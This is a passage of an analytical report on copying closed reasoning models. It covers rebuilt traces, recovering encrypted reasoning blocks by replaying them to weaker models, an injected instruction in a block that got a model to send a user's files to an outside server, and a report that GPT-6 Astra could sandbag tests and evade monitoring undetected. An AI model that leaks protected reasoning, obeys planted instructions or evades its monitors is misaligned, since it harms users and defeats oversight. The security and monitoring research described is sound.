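Another substitute is to have the student write its own reasoning and ask the closed model to grade it. This extends reinforcement learning to work that a program can't check, such as essays, legal arguments and most mathematical proofs. The copier needs only the grade, so hiding the closed model's reasoning does little to stop this, and the query ratio stays close to 1.

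Javaheri and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that copiers used a closed model to score attempts during reinforcement learning. They don't measure how much a student gains from this, and neither do the other three studies. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, whereas a rebuilt trace provides thousands of tokens to learn from. Grading is therefore probably an inefficient way to teach a student something entirely new, but a good way to improve skills it already partly has.

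Grading requests are also hard to tell from legitimate use. Shen and colleagues asked Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna to judge how closely rebuilt traces resembled true ones. Wang used GPT-6.1 Sol to rate how genuine the traces looked and stopped training when the ratings levelled off.

### The cost in queries and computing

Rebuilding the missing reasoning requires no extra queries to the closed model. The copier sends each question once, as it would if the full trace were visible, then reconstructs the reasoning on its own computers or with open models.

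| Approach | Queries to the closed model | The copier's additional work |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 | Summarise traces for 10,000 other questions, train a 7-billion-parameter model, write 10,000 traces |
| Javaheri and colleagues | About 8,000 | Write the traces with an untrained 3-billion-parameter model |
| Shen and colleagues | Up to 5,000 | Collect about 10,000 traces from open models, train a 4-billion-parameter model, write up to 5,000 traces |
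| Wang | 5,000, or none if the answers are already public | Train a generator and a critic, write 5,000 traces |
| Open-weight traces | None | Run the open model, or download published traces |
| Grading | One for each graded attempt | Generate the attempts and run reinforcement learning |

Zhang and colleagues paid $173.28 for the 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini, or less than 2 cents each. If the rebuilt traces were as long as those for R1, their own model wrote about 50 million tokens, which is a small job for a company that trains language models. Javaheri and colleagues consider their rebuilding step cheap compared with the reinforcement learning that follows. A serious copier would probably do that reinforcement learning anyway.

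Grading takes more queries. Marking eight attempts at each of 8,000 questions would take 64,000. Each query could cost less, because the closed model would mostly process input tokens instead of generating output tokens. OpenAI charged $0.75 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4 mini and $4.50 per million output tokens, though any hidden reasoning about the grade would count as output.

If training on rebuilt traces works less well than training on true ones, a copier might try to compensate with more queries. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of queries to GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen scored 38.8% on JEEBench with 5,000 queries, 43.7% with 10,000 and 44.5% with 15,000. The last 5,000 queries added less than a point, so extra queries might not close a gap as large as the 7 points between rebuilt and true traces when R1 was the target.

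## Can the hidden reasoning itself be extracted?

Hidden reasoning could be extracted for part of 2026. Security researchers recovered traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and Anthropic and OpenAI say that rivals tried to do the same. The weak point was the encrypted block in which these companies send the traces to customers.

### Why customers hold the reasoning at all

Suppose a customer gets the answer 120 to the baker problem and then asks, "What if she sold half?" The model needs the total of 160, which it worked out in its trace and left out of its answer. It can work out the total again, but repeating earlier reasoning becomes wasteful on long tasks. A model fixing a program may make dozens of tool calls, and after each one the customer's software sends a new request with the result. Without its earlier reasoning, the model would have to reconstruct its plan every time.

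The provider could keep each trace on its own servers and give the customer a random reference number, but this takes storage and complicates the API. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers usually encrypt the trace instead and let the customer's software store it. The software sends the encrypted trace back with the next request, and the provider decrypts it for the model.

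Encryption keeps the customer from reading the trace, and an authentication tag keeps the customer from changing it. The provider computes the tag with a secret key:

tag = MAC(key, encrypted trace, context).

MAC stands for message authentication code. Nobody can compute a valid tag without the key, so if a customer changes one character of the block, the tag no longer matches and the provider can reject the block. The context is any other information the provider wants the tag to cover. If it includes the customer's account number, for example, the tag won't match when the block arrives from another account.

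A tag that doesn't cover the context proves only that the provider made the block and that nobody has altered it. The block is safe only if it is also in the right place. The table shows what the provider should bind the block to and which legitimate uses this makes harder.

| Binding | What can happen without it | What becomes harder with it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | A stranger can reuse a block from a published log | Continuing a session that someone else has shared |
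| The conversation and its earlier messages | A user can put the block into an invented conversation | Editing or shortening a conversation |
| The model | A weaker model can read a stronger model's reasoning | Switching models partway through a task |

### How researchers recovered the traces

The cryptographer Matthew Green showed in May 2026 that customers could replay blocks out of order and in other conversations. He said the providers he notified didn't acknowledge any security implications. Panfilov and colleagues tested Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July and found that the blocks also worked for other users and often with other models. They inferred that each provider protected all its blocks with a single key, but the providers haven't published the details of their designs.

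The researchers extracted the reasoning without breaking the encryption. A model needs its earlier reasoning in readable form to continue from it, so the provider decrypts any block it accepts. The researchers gave blocks from strong models to weaker models from the same company and got the weaker models to write out the contents, without ever asking the strong models to reveal anything. Companies train their best models hard to refuse such requests, but their cheaper models had weaker defences.

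Providers differed in which models could use a given block. The Gemini models in the test could all use one another's blocks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could use blocks from earlier generations. The Claude models could also use one another's blocks, except for Claude Fable 5's, which only Fable 5 could use. So Anthropic could already restrict a block to one model, but hadn't done so for the other models' blocks.

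Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces to check against, so they divided the length of each recovered trace by the reasoning-token count that the API reports for billing. Over 120 programming problems per model, the median ratio was 1.00 for all three companies, and between 82% and 89% of the traces were within 5% of the reported length. The recovered text was about five times as long as the summaries.

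A model inventing plausible reasoning would have no information about the original's length, so such close agreement is hard to explain unless the weaker models were mostly copying. Matching lengths don't prove that every word is right, but a few wrong words in a trace of several thousand tokens would hardly matter to a distiller.

Recovering a trace took one request to produce it and at least one more to decode it, for a query ratio of about 2, though some OpenAI blocks took several attempts. Panfilov and colleagues estimated that decoding 10,000 long traces would cost about $720, or 7 cents each, in addition to the cost of producing them. A copier who used blocks that other people had published wouldn't need to send the strong model any requests, so a provider monitoring that model would have no suspicious requests to detect.

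Some of the reasoning recovered from GPT-5 was hard to read because it consisted of fragments with missing words. The researchers found this style more often in OpenAI's models than in Claude or Gemini. It is unclear how well a student model would learn from it.

### Secrets in published logs

Developers often publish records of their work with AI agents, including the encrypted blocks. The researchers collected 6,708 such records from the code-sharing site GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and decoded 315,320 blocks. They used a language model to search the decoded text and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that give software access to online services.

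Some of the personal information belonged to fictional people in benchmark tests. But the records of real users' work contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 30 personal email addresses. Only 0.3% of the blocks leaked anything private, but because a long record has many blocks, 4.9% of the records had at least one leak.

A common cause was a request to remove private information. When a user asked an agent to clean up a project before publication, the model's hidden reasoning listed the passwords to delete. The user could then check the visible text, find nothing wrong and publish the reasoning block with the passwords inside. Of the 704 private items the researchers recovered from hidden reasoning in real users' conversations, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible text.

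The other 640 items also provide a check on the decoding. In the researchers' main example, the weaker model received only the block, without the surrounding conversation. If they decoded the published blocks the same way, the model could hardly have guessed a random key that matched the one in the visible text.

The blocks' portability created two other dangers. If a model reasoned about something harmful but left it out of its answer, an attacker could recover it from the block. An attacker could also hide an instruction in a block and share the session. In the researchers' demonstration, a model that continued from such a block treated the instruction as its own earlier thinking and wrote a script that sent the user's files to an outside server.

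### The fixes and a second route

The researchers told Microsoft, Hugging Face and the three providers about the problem before publishing their paper in August. The providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working. Panfilov and colleagues write that providers largely fixed the problem by checking blocks more strictly, for example by including session information in the tag, so that a block works only in its own conversation and with its own model.

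They also recommend training the weaker models to refuse, watching for accounts that submit the same block in many conversations, and cancelling misused blocks. Even with these measures, the model must read its own reasoning, so someone can still try to persuade the original model to reveal it within the original conversation. This is why the researchers call encrypted reasoning only "semi-hidden". A provider could avoid storing blocks by deleting each trace after the answer, but the model would then lose access to its earlier reasoning.

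OpenAI's August fixes didn't cover compaction, its feature that shortens a long conversation into an encrypted item. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Xint found a way to use compaction to carry hidden reasoning to another model, which could then reveal it. OpenAI fixed this on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint didn't report training a student model on the reasoning it recovered.

### What the companies say copiers have tried

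The following accounts are the companies' own claims, and outsiders can't see the account records on which they rely.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* puts the total at about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million interactions. Anthropic claimed that Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, first collected ordinary outputs and later tried "to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces". Anthropic attributed the campaign to Moonshot because the requests' metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees.

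Google and OpenAI raised similar concerns that month. Toner cites a Google threat report that covers distillation. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using "obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defences.

In September, Anthropic said that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, according to Tom's Hardware. It also said that Moonshot had saved Claude's encrypted reasoning and got Claude to turn it back into readable text in new sessions. Green had warned about this kind of replay in May.

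OpenAI's own account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, dates the first activity to early July and describes the attempts as consistent with distillation. OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and says it had completely stopped the campaign by 28 July. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that a wider investigation found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts. One of the operators' methods was to take encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask a model in another to reveal it. They didn't break the encryption or get into a database.

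OpenAI believes people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but it isn't sure that all the users belonged to one group. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of Moonshot's involvement. OpenAI also called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. Independent researchers were testing the same weakness in July, so an extraction attempt alone doesn't identify a rival developer.

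In July Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial came about two months before the September accusations, so it doesn't address their details.

The dates don't fit well with Business Today's suggestion that this campaign may have helped to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, eight days before the surge in requests. Only the low-volume activity of early July came before the release, and that would have been very late to affect the model. The traces could have been intended for a later model. Anthropic's February accusation concerns an earlier period.

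### Does Kimi K3's resemblance to Claude prove distillation?

Panfilov and colleagues noticed another possible connection when they started Kimi K3's reasoning with a short piece of reasoning recovered from Claude Opus 4.8 and let Kimi continue. Kimi's reasoning and visible answers both shifted towards Claude's style, and some answers were almost identical to Claude's. The researchers saw no comparable effect in other models, such as Inkling.

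This would make sense if Moonshot had trained Kimi on Claude's traces, but there are other explanations. Language models tend to continue in the style of the text they receive, and some do so more strongly than others. The comparison with Inkling makes it less likely that this tendency fully explains the result, but ruling that out would require testing many more models and using openings written by models other than Claude.

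The problem itself can also make the answers similar. In the researchers' example, a physics question about seven connected optical cavities, both models treat the photons as "hard-core bosons" and convert them into free fermions. This is a known method, and Kimi used it even without Claude's opening, so the shared method is weaker evidence than the change in wording and layout.

Even if Kimi learned this style from Claude, the similarity can't show how. Published logs contain a lot of Claude's visible text, which a developer could collect without sending Anthropic any requests. Moonshot could also have trained on Claude's ordinary answers without recovering any hidden traces. The researchers reasonably call their analysis exploratory and use it to probe for distillation. Proving that Moonshot used hidden traces would require its training data or records that connect particular requests to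 that data.

### How much are traces worth to copiers?

If the companies' reports are right, at least one developer thought hidden reasoning was worth running thousands of accounts to get, even though it could have trained on visible answers, used an open model's traces or rebuilt the missing reasoning itself.

The extraction attempts are weaker evidence that traces make a rival's model much better. At 7 cents a trace, a copier could try extraction without being confident that it would help. Javaheri and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, small student models trained on extracted traces did little better than those trained on rebuilt ones. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown what the alleged copiers gained.

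If all 16,000 requests in OpenAI's two-day surge had succeeded, they would have produced enough traces for an experiment or for training on a narrow subject. That is more than the 10,000 traces Zhang and colleagues used for each student model, but only about 6% of the 283,335 in Griot and colleagues' larger comparison.

Most of the traffic that Anthropic reported in February seems to have had a different purpose. The company attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, another Chinese developer, which it said was after programming by AI agents and tool use. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax switched to it within 24 hours. A copier can learn much of both skills from visible code and tool calls, so hidden traces, though valuable, are not the only thing worth copying.

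### OpenAI's extraction tests

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 with stronger protection for their reasoning. Each block of reasoning is now tied to the conversation that produced it. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). Older models with weaker safeguards can no longer read the new models' blocks.

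OpenAI also trains the models to refuse extraction attempts and uses classifiers to check inputs and outputs. These checks cover the data a model sends to other software, where its reasoning might otherwise leak. When OpenAI confirms an extraction campaign, it acts against the whole network of accounts involved. Asianet Newsable reports that this has affected thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

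To measure the improvement, OpenAI had six attacker models try to extract reasoning, adapting their attempts to the responses they got. OKDIARIO reports the average success rates. OpenAI tested the older model with its original safeguards and says it is now adding some of the new ones to that model.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
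| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These rates give a rough estimate of how many more queries a copier needs on the new model. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, the copier needs 1/p attempts on average for each trace. For earlier reasoning, that is about 2 attempts on the old model and 500 on the new one, or 270 times as many. For current reasoning, it is about 4 on the old model and 111 on the new one, or 25 times as many.

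A copier would choose whichever method took fewer attempts per trace. On GPT-6 Astra that was an attack on earlier reasoning, which took about 1.9 attempts. On GPT-6.2 Astra it is an attack on current reasoning, which takes 111, or about 60 times as many. Collecting 10,000 traces would therefore take about 1.1 million attempts instead of 19,000. If each account sent about four requests, as users in the July surge did, the copier would need nearly 280,000 accounts. It could use fewer accounts by sending more requests from each, but OpenAI would find those accounts more easily.

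The calculation fails if successes aren't spread evenly. An average of 0.9% could mean that every attack occasionally works, or that one works often and the rest never do. In the second case, a copier who found the successful attack would need far fewer than 111 attempts. The number of attempts OpenAI made is also unconfirmed, as is whether it counted recovering part of a trace as a success. The number of attempts matters most for the 0.2% figure, which would be a single success in a test of 500.

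Still, both rates fell enough to suggest a real improvement against the attacks OpenAI tried. The rate for replays fell more, as one would expect, because tying a block to its conversation can stop a replay however someone words the request, while protecting current reasoning still depends on the model's refusals and the classifiers. OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so the published rates don't show how much each contributed.

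An internal test can't show how the system will hold up against methods its designers didn't think of. Attacker models that adapt their prompts may still overlook a weakness in another part of the service. OpenAI said in September that it still had to bring versions of its models hosted by partner companies up to the same level of protection. The August fixes stopped the replay of reasoning into other models but left Xint's route through compaction open, so they would have done well on a test limited to replay.

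## What do the restrictions cost users, researchers and auditors?

A copier who can't get a model's reasoning trace can train on a rebuilt one. A rebuilt trace doesn't help a customer who wants to know why the model made a particular mistake, because it may not match what the original model did. Auditors have the same problem, so some of the restrictions may hurt honest users more than copiers.

### Debugging prompts and agents

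Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to delete a project's temporary files, and it deletes a folder of customer records. The log of tool calls records the deletion but not the reason. The full reasoning trace might show that the agent assumed any folder nobody had opened for a month was temporary, and the developer could correct that assumption with one sentence in the prompt. If the developer saw only a summary such as "Removed files that were no longer needed", they wouldn't know what to correct.

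O'Shei argues that OpenAI's restrictions make a faulty process harder to notice quickly, and that people may notice it only after it has done something destructive. He accepts that reasoning traces aren't always reliable, but says they are often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. He gives no figures for how often the restrictions delay detection.

Some of this checking can be automatic. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a program that searches an agent's trace for language acknowledging a risk, then flags the run if the agent makes a forbidden tool call anyway. It needs no second model, but it misses risks that the agent words unexpectedly and works only on models with visible traces. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the rise or fall of a model's uncertainty along the trace to predict whether its answer will be right, and tests how early it can do so.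 A customer with that information could stop a failing attempt before paying for all of it.

Customers of closed models can still see tool calls and block the forbidden ones. They lose the early warning and the explanation.

### Checking the bill

In an example from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), one request uses 2,624 reasoning tokens that the customer pays for but can't read. At GPT-5.4 mini's price of $4.50 per million output tokens, those tokens would cost about 1.2 cents. According to *CoIn* (2025), reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one, so most of a customer's output bill may be for hidden text.

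*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls the resulting risk "token inflation". A provider could report more tokens than the model wrote, or pad the reasoning with filler that takes little compute to generate. If the count were 20% too high, a customer spending $100,000 a month on reasoning would overpay by about $16,700 and could not detect this from the responses.

*CoIn* proposes a way for customers to check the token count while the text stays secret. But *Token Inflation* (2026) shows that a provider could defeat this check by reusing or inventing plausible blocks of reasoning, and could report nearly 16 times the true number of tokens on average. Against another auditing method, a provider could inflate the count by 51% even if the customer could read the whole trace, because software can split the same word into tokens in different ways.

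Billing is therefore a weaker argument for visible traces than it first appears, because a reliable count requires evidence that the provider doesn't control. These papers describe what a dishonest provider could do, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has done it.

### Studying and monitoring the reasoning

A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its trace mentions the professor. *Mind the GAP* cites a study in which models that used a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. When a closed model shows only a summary of its trace, and the summary doesn't mention the professor, researchers can't tell whether the model left the hint out of its reasoning or the summariser dropped it.

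Hiding reasoning can also make misconduct harder to detect. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors detected much less from small open models' answers than from their reasoning. In several examples, the reasoning connected the answer to a cue in the prompt, but the answer left out that connection, even though the model had been asked for a brief explanation.

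*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested eight monitor models on 237 worked physics solutions, 24 of which reached the right answer despite a false step. Telling the monitors the correct answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points, but didn't help them with those 24. One of the 24 correctly predicted that a violin's resonance frequency would fall, but only because the model that wrote it had confused the frequency with the amplitude. Nobody could find that mistake without reading the working. Only two of the 24 had such a serious flaw in the argument for the answer, though. The rest mostly involved side claims, harmless slips or errors that the model later corrected.

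A provider's summary reveals more than the answer alone but less than the full trace. Panfilov and colleagues compared summaries with the hidden reasoning they had recovered, and found one that described the answer's formatting but left out all the mathematics. They also found that in 9 of 18 traces from Claude Opus, the model stated the answer before deriving it. An auditor would want to know this, since the derivation might be a justification for a guess, but a summary that put the derivation first would hide the original order.

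Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that summaries may remove hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, which help a monitor judge how confident the model was. Summaries may also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Li and colleagues didn't test this on commercial summaries, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

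Their own experiments show that a full trace doesn't guarantee good monitoring. They had a jury of three OpenAI models judge other models' analyses of possible security flaws. The jury was given the code, the full trace, the final answer and a reference answer. On one model's analyses, the jury's verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time, whereas calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. Across three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A human expert with the same materials agreed with the original human labels considerably more often than the jury did. Full traces may therefore be more useful to a human auditor than to today's automated monitors.

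### Measuring confidence and running benchmarks

A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70%, about 70% are right. With log-probabilities, a researcher can get the probability of a one-token answer from a single request. Without them, the researcher can repeat the question and count how often the answer appears. Estimating a probability of 0.7 this way, with a typical error of 5 percentage points, takes about 84 requests instead of one, a query ratio of 84.

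The researcher can also ask the model to state a percentage, which takes only one request but may give a different result. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a trained observer model was better at telling good behaviour from bad when its score came from its token log-probabilities than when it reasoned first and then stated a percentage. Because the second method also added reasoning, the drop may not be due to the stated percentages alone.

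Log-probabilities would be less useful for measuring a reasoning model's confidence, because they show only how confident the model is after one particular trace. Measuring its overall confidence would still require repeated attempts.

Likelihood-based benchmarks are affected more. The researcher supplies several possible continuations of a text and checks which one the model considers most probable, without asking it to write anything. This requires log-probabilities for supplied text, which OpenAI's chat interface doesn't return. A researcher can reword the test as a multiple-choice question and read the letter the model picks, but that also measures how well the model handles the format. Restoring log-probabilities for supplied text would be risky for a provider, because a copier needs them for on-policy distillation.

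### Detecting a silent change to a model

Customers often build software around one version of a model, and researchers need the version they use to stay the same during an experiment. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* couldn't fully rule out that unannounced updates to the commercial monitors had affected its results. Models' behavior can also change by accident, as in 2025, when faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's responses worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

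*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* detects changes as follows.

1. Send the same short prompt ten times, asking for one token each time, and save the log-probabilities. The researchers used the letter "x".
2. Send the prompt another ten times at a later date.
3. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest log-probability in that response, because its real value can't be higher.
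4. Average each token's log-probabilities within each batch, then calculate the typical difference between the batches.
5. Shuffle all 20 responses, split them into two random groups and recalculate the difference. Repeat this many times. If random splits rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

For n tokens with averages a in the first batch and b in the second, the difference is

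S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n.

In the Canberra example, suppose the average for "Canberra" moves from −0.35 to −0.41 and the average for "Sydney" moves from −1.35 to −1.23. Then S is (0.06 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.09. If only 1 in 1,000 random splits gives an S of 0.09 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The researchers sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (individual providers' versions of particular models) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, and none affected OpenAI's endpoints. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, refused to give details about the suspected changes, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. The test works only on endpoints that provide log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, did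 so.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a replacement that needs only text. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of 0, small variations in the computation make the model return either token. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so the model then returns the same token every time. If both tokens are equally likely to be returned, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving three identical responses to one such prompt, but only about a 0.1% chance of doing so on all five prompts that the test uses.

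The table compares how many new requests each check needs once the reference responses exist. Accuracy is the chance that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one.

| Test | Interface returns | Requests per check | Query ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 10 | 1 | 92% |
| Tied prompts | Text | 15 | 1.5 | About 90% |
| Comparing 50-token responses | Text | 250 | 25 | 67% |
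| Scores on algebra questions | Text | 1,000 | 100 | 88% |

The tied-prompt test's accuracy was measured on a larger set of models, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. The test also takes more preparation: finding a tied prompt took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial endpoints, and the five prompts then need 250 reference responses. This is little extra work for anyone who checks every hour. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

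Losing log-probabilities therefore does little harm where the new test works. Chauvin and colleagues found tied prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints, but they chose relatively cheap ones, so the share may differ for the most expensive models. The test failed on two endpoints that hid the reasoning trace, because the first token the model wrote was in the hidden part. It would also be hard to use on the recent Claude models that don't let customers lower the temperature. Other restrictions can therefore block the test even though it doesn't need log-probabilities.

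### The argument for deeper access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that nobody can audit a model properly just by sending it prompts and reading its outputs. An auditor may never send the prompt that triggers a rare failure. With access to the model's parameters and internal computations, the auditor can search for such prompts systematically, study what the model represents internally, and fine-tune it to see whether its refusals hide dangerous abilities. The researchers also want auditors to see training data, documentation and internal test results.

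Visible traces and log-probabilities would still fall well short of this standard, because they give only a partial view of the model and the trace may not faithfully reflect its reasoning. But they are the easiest to supply of the things Casper and colleagues want, and they don't require handing over the model. Withholding them further weakens an already limited audit.

Developers reply that they do this monitoring themselves. OpenAI monitors full traces when its staff use GPT-6 Astra and similar models, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). For outside customers, it monitors all of Astra's work with tools for signs of misaligned behaviour. Developers can also argue that publishing traces would help others copy their models and create pressure to make the traces look good.

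Internal monitoring can catch misconduct, but outsiders have to trust the company's account of how well it works. OpenAI says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but customers who see only summaries can't check how large the decline is or whether it continues in later models. The decline also weakens the case for public traces, since they would be less informative to outsiders too.

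A company would have less reason to train its chains of thought to look polite if it showed them only to a few researchers who had agreed not to publish embarrassing passages, rather than to customers. The risk of rivals training on the chains of thought would depend on how much material the researchers received.

### Middle courses

The following options would restore some of what users and auditors have lost. The second column describes the position in 2026.

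| Option | Availability | What a copier could still gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces for vetted researchers | Some joint research; no open application scheme confirmed | Complete training examples, if the researchers leak them |
| Log-probabilities for vetted researchers | Unconfirmed | Soft labels, if the researchers leak them |
| A limited number of log-probabilities | Up to 20 per token on some OpenAI models | Much of the benefit of full soft labels |
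| Rounded or noisy log-probabilities | Unconfirmed as a deliberate defence | Less accurate soft labels |
| Limits on volume | Common | The same material, spread over many accounts |
| Analysis inside the provider's systems | Proposed; regular access for outsiders unconfirmed | Published results only, if the provider controls what leaves |

A quota on full traces could separate auditors from copiers fairly well. Li and colleagues used 200 outputs in their security study, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* used 237 solutions. An allowance of 500 traces would be enough for either study but would give a dishonest researcher only 5% of the 10,000 that Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov used for each student. Some research needs far more traces. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study in which OpenAI and several universities used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether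 13 models, including closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, could alter their reasoning on request. A study of this size would exceed a quota of 500, so it would probably still need a developer as a partner, and the developer would have a say in the research questions.

Ordinary volume limits are much weaker because copiers can open more accounts. In the campaigns against OpenAI and Anthropic that Tom's Hardware describes, the accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day. No provider could set a limit that low without losing real customers. A quota for vetted researchers avoids this problem because the provider knows who they are.

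Log-probabilities are easier to ration, since the test for changed models needs them for only one token. A provider could return them for just the first token of each response. A distiller who wanted soft labels for a whole answer would then need a separate request for every token. The provider could also add noise without invalidating the test, as long as it adds the same noise every time a customer repeats a prompt, because the noise then cancels out when the customer compares the two batches. This arrangement would still rule out likelihood-based benchmarks and limit calibration to one-token answers.

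Analysis inside the provider's systems could allow the most thorough audits. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their own tests on a model's internal computations through a controlled interface that doesn't let them download its parameters. Similarly, an auditor might submit a monitor, run it on 100,000 traces on the provider's computers, and receive only the number it flagged as suspicious. A copier would learn almost nothing from that number, but an auditor who can't read any of the flagged traces can't tell real misconduct from the monitor's mistakes. Letting the auditor read a few hundred of them would solve most of that problem and release far fewer traces than a copier needs.
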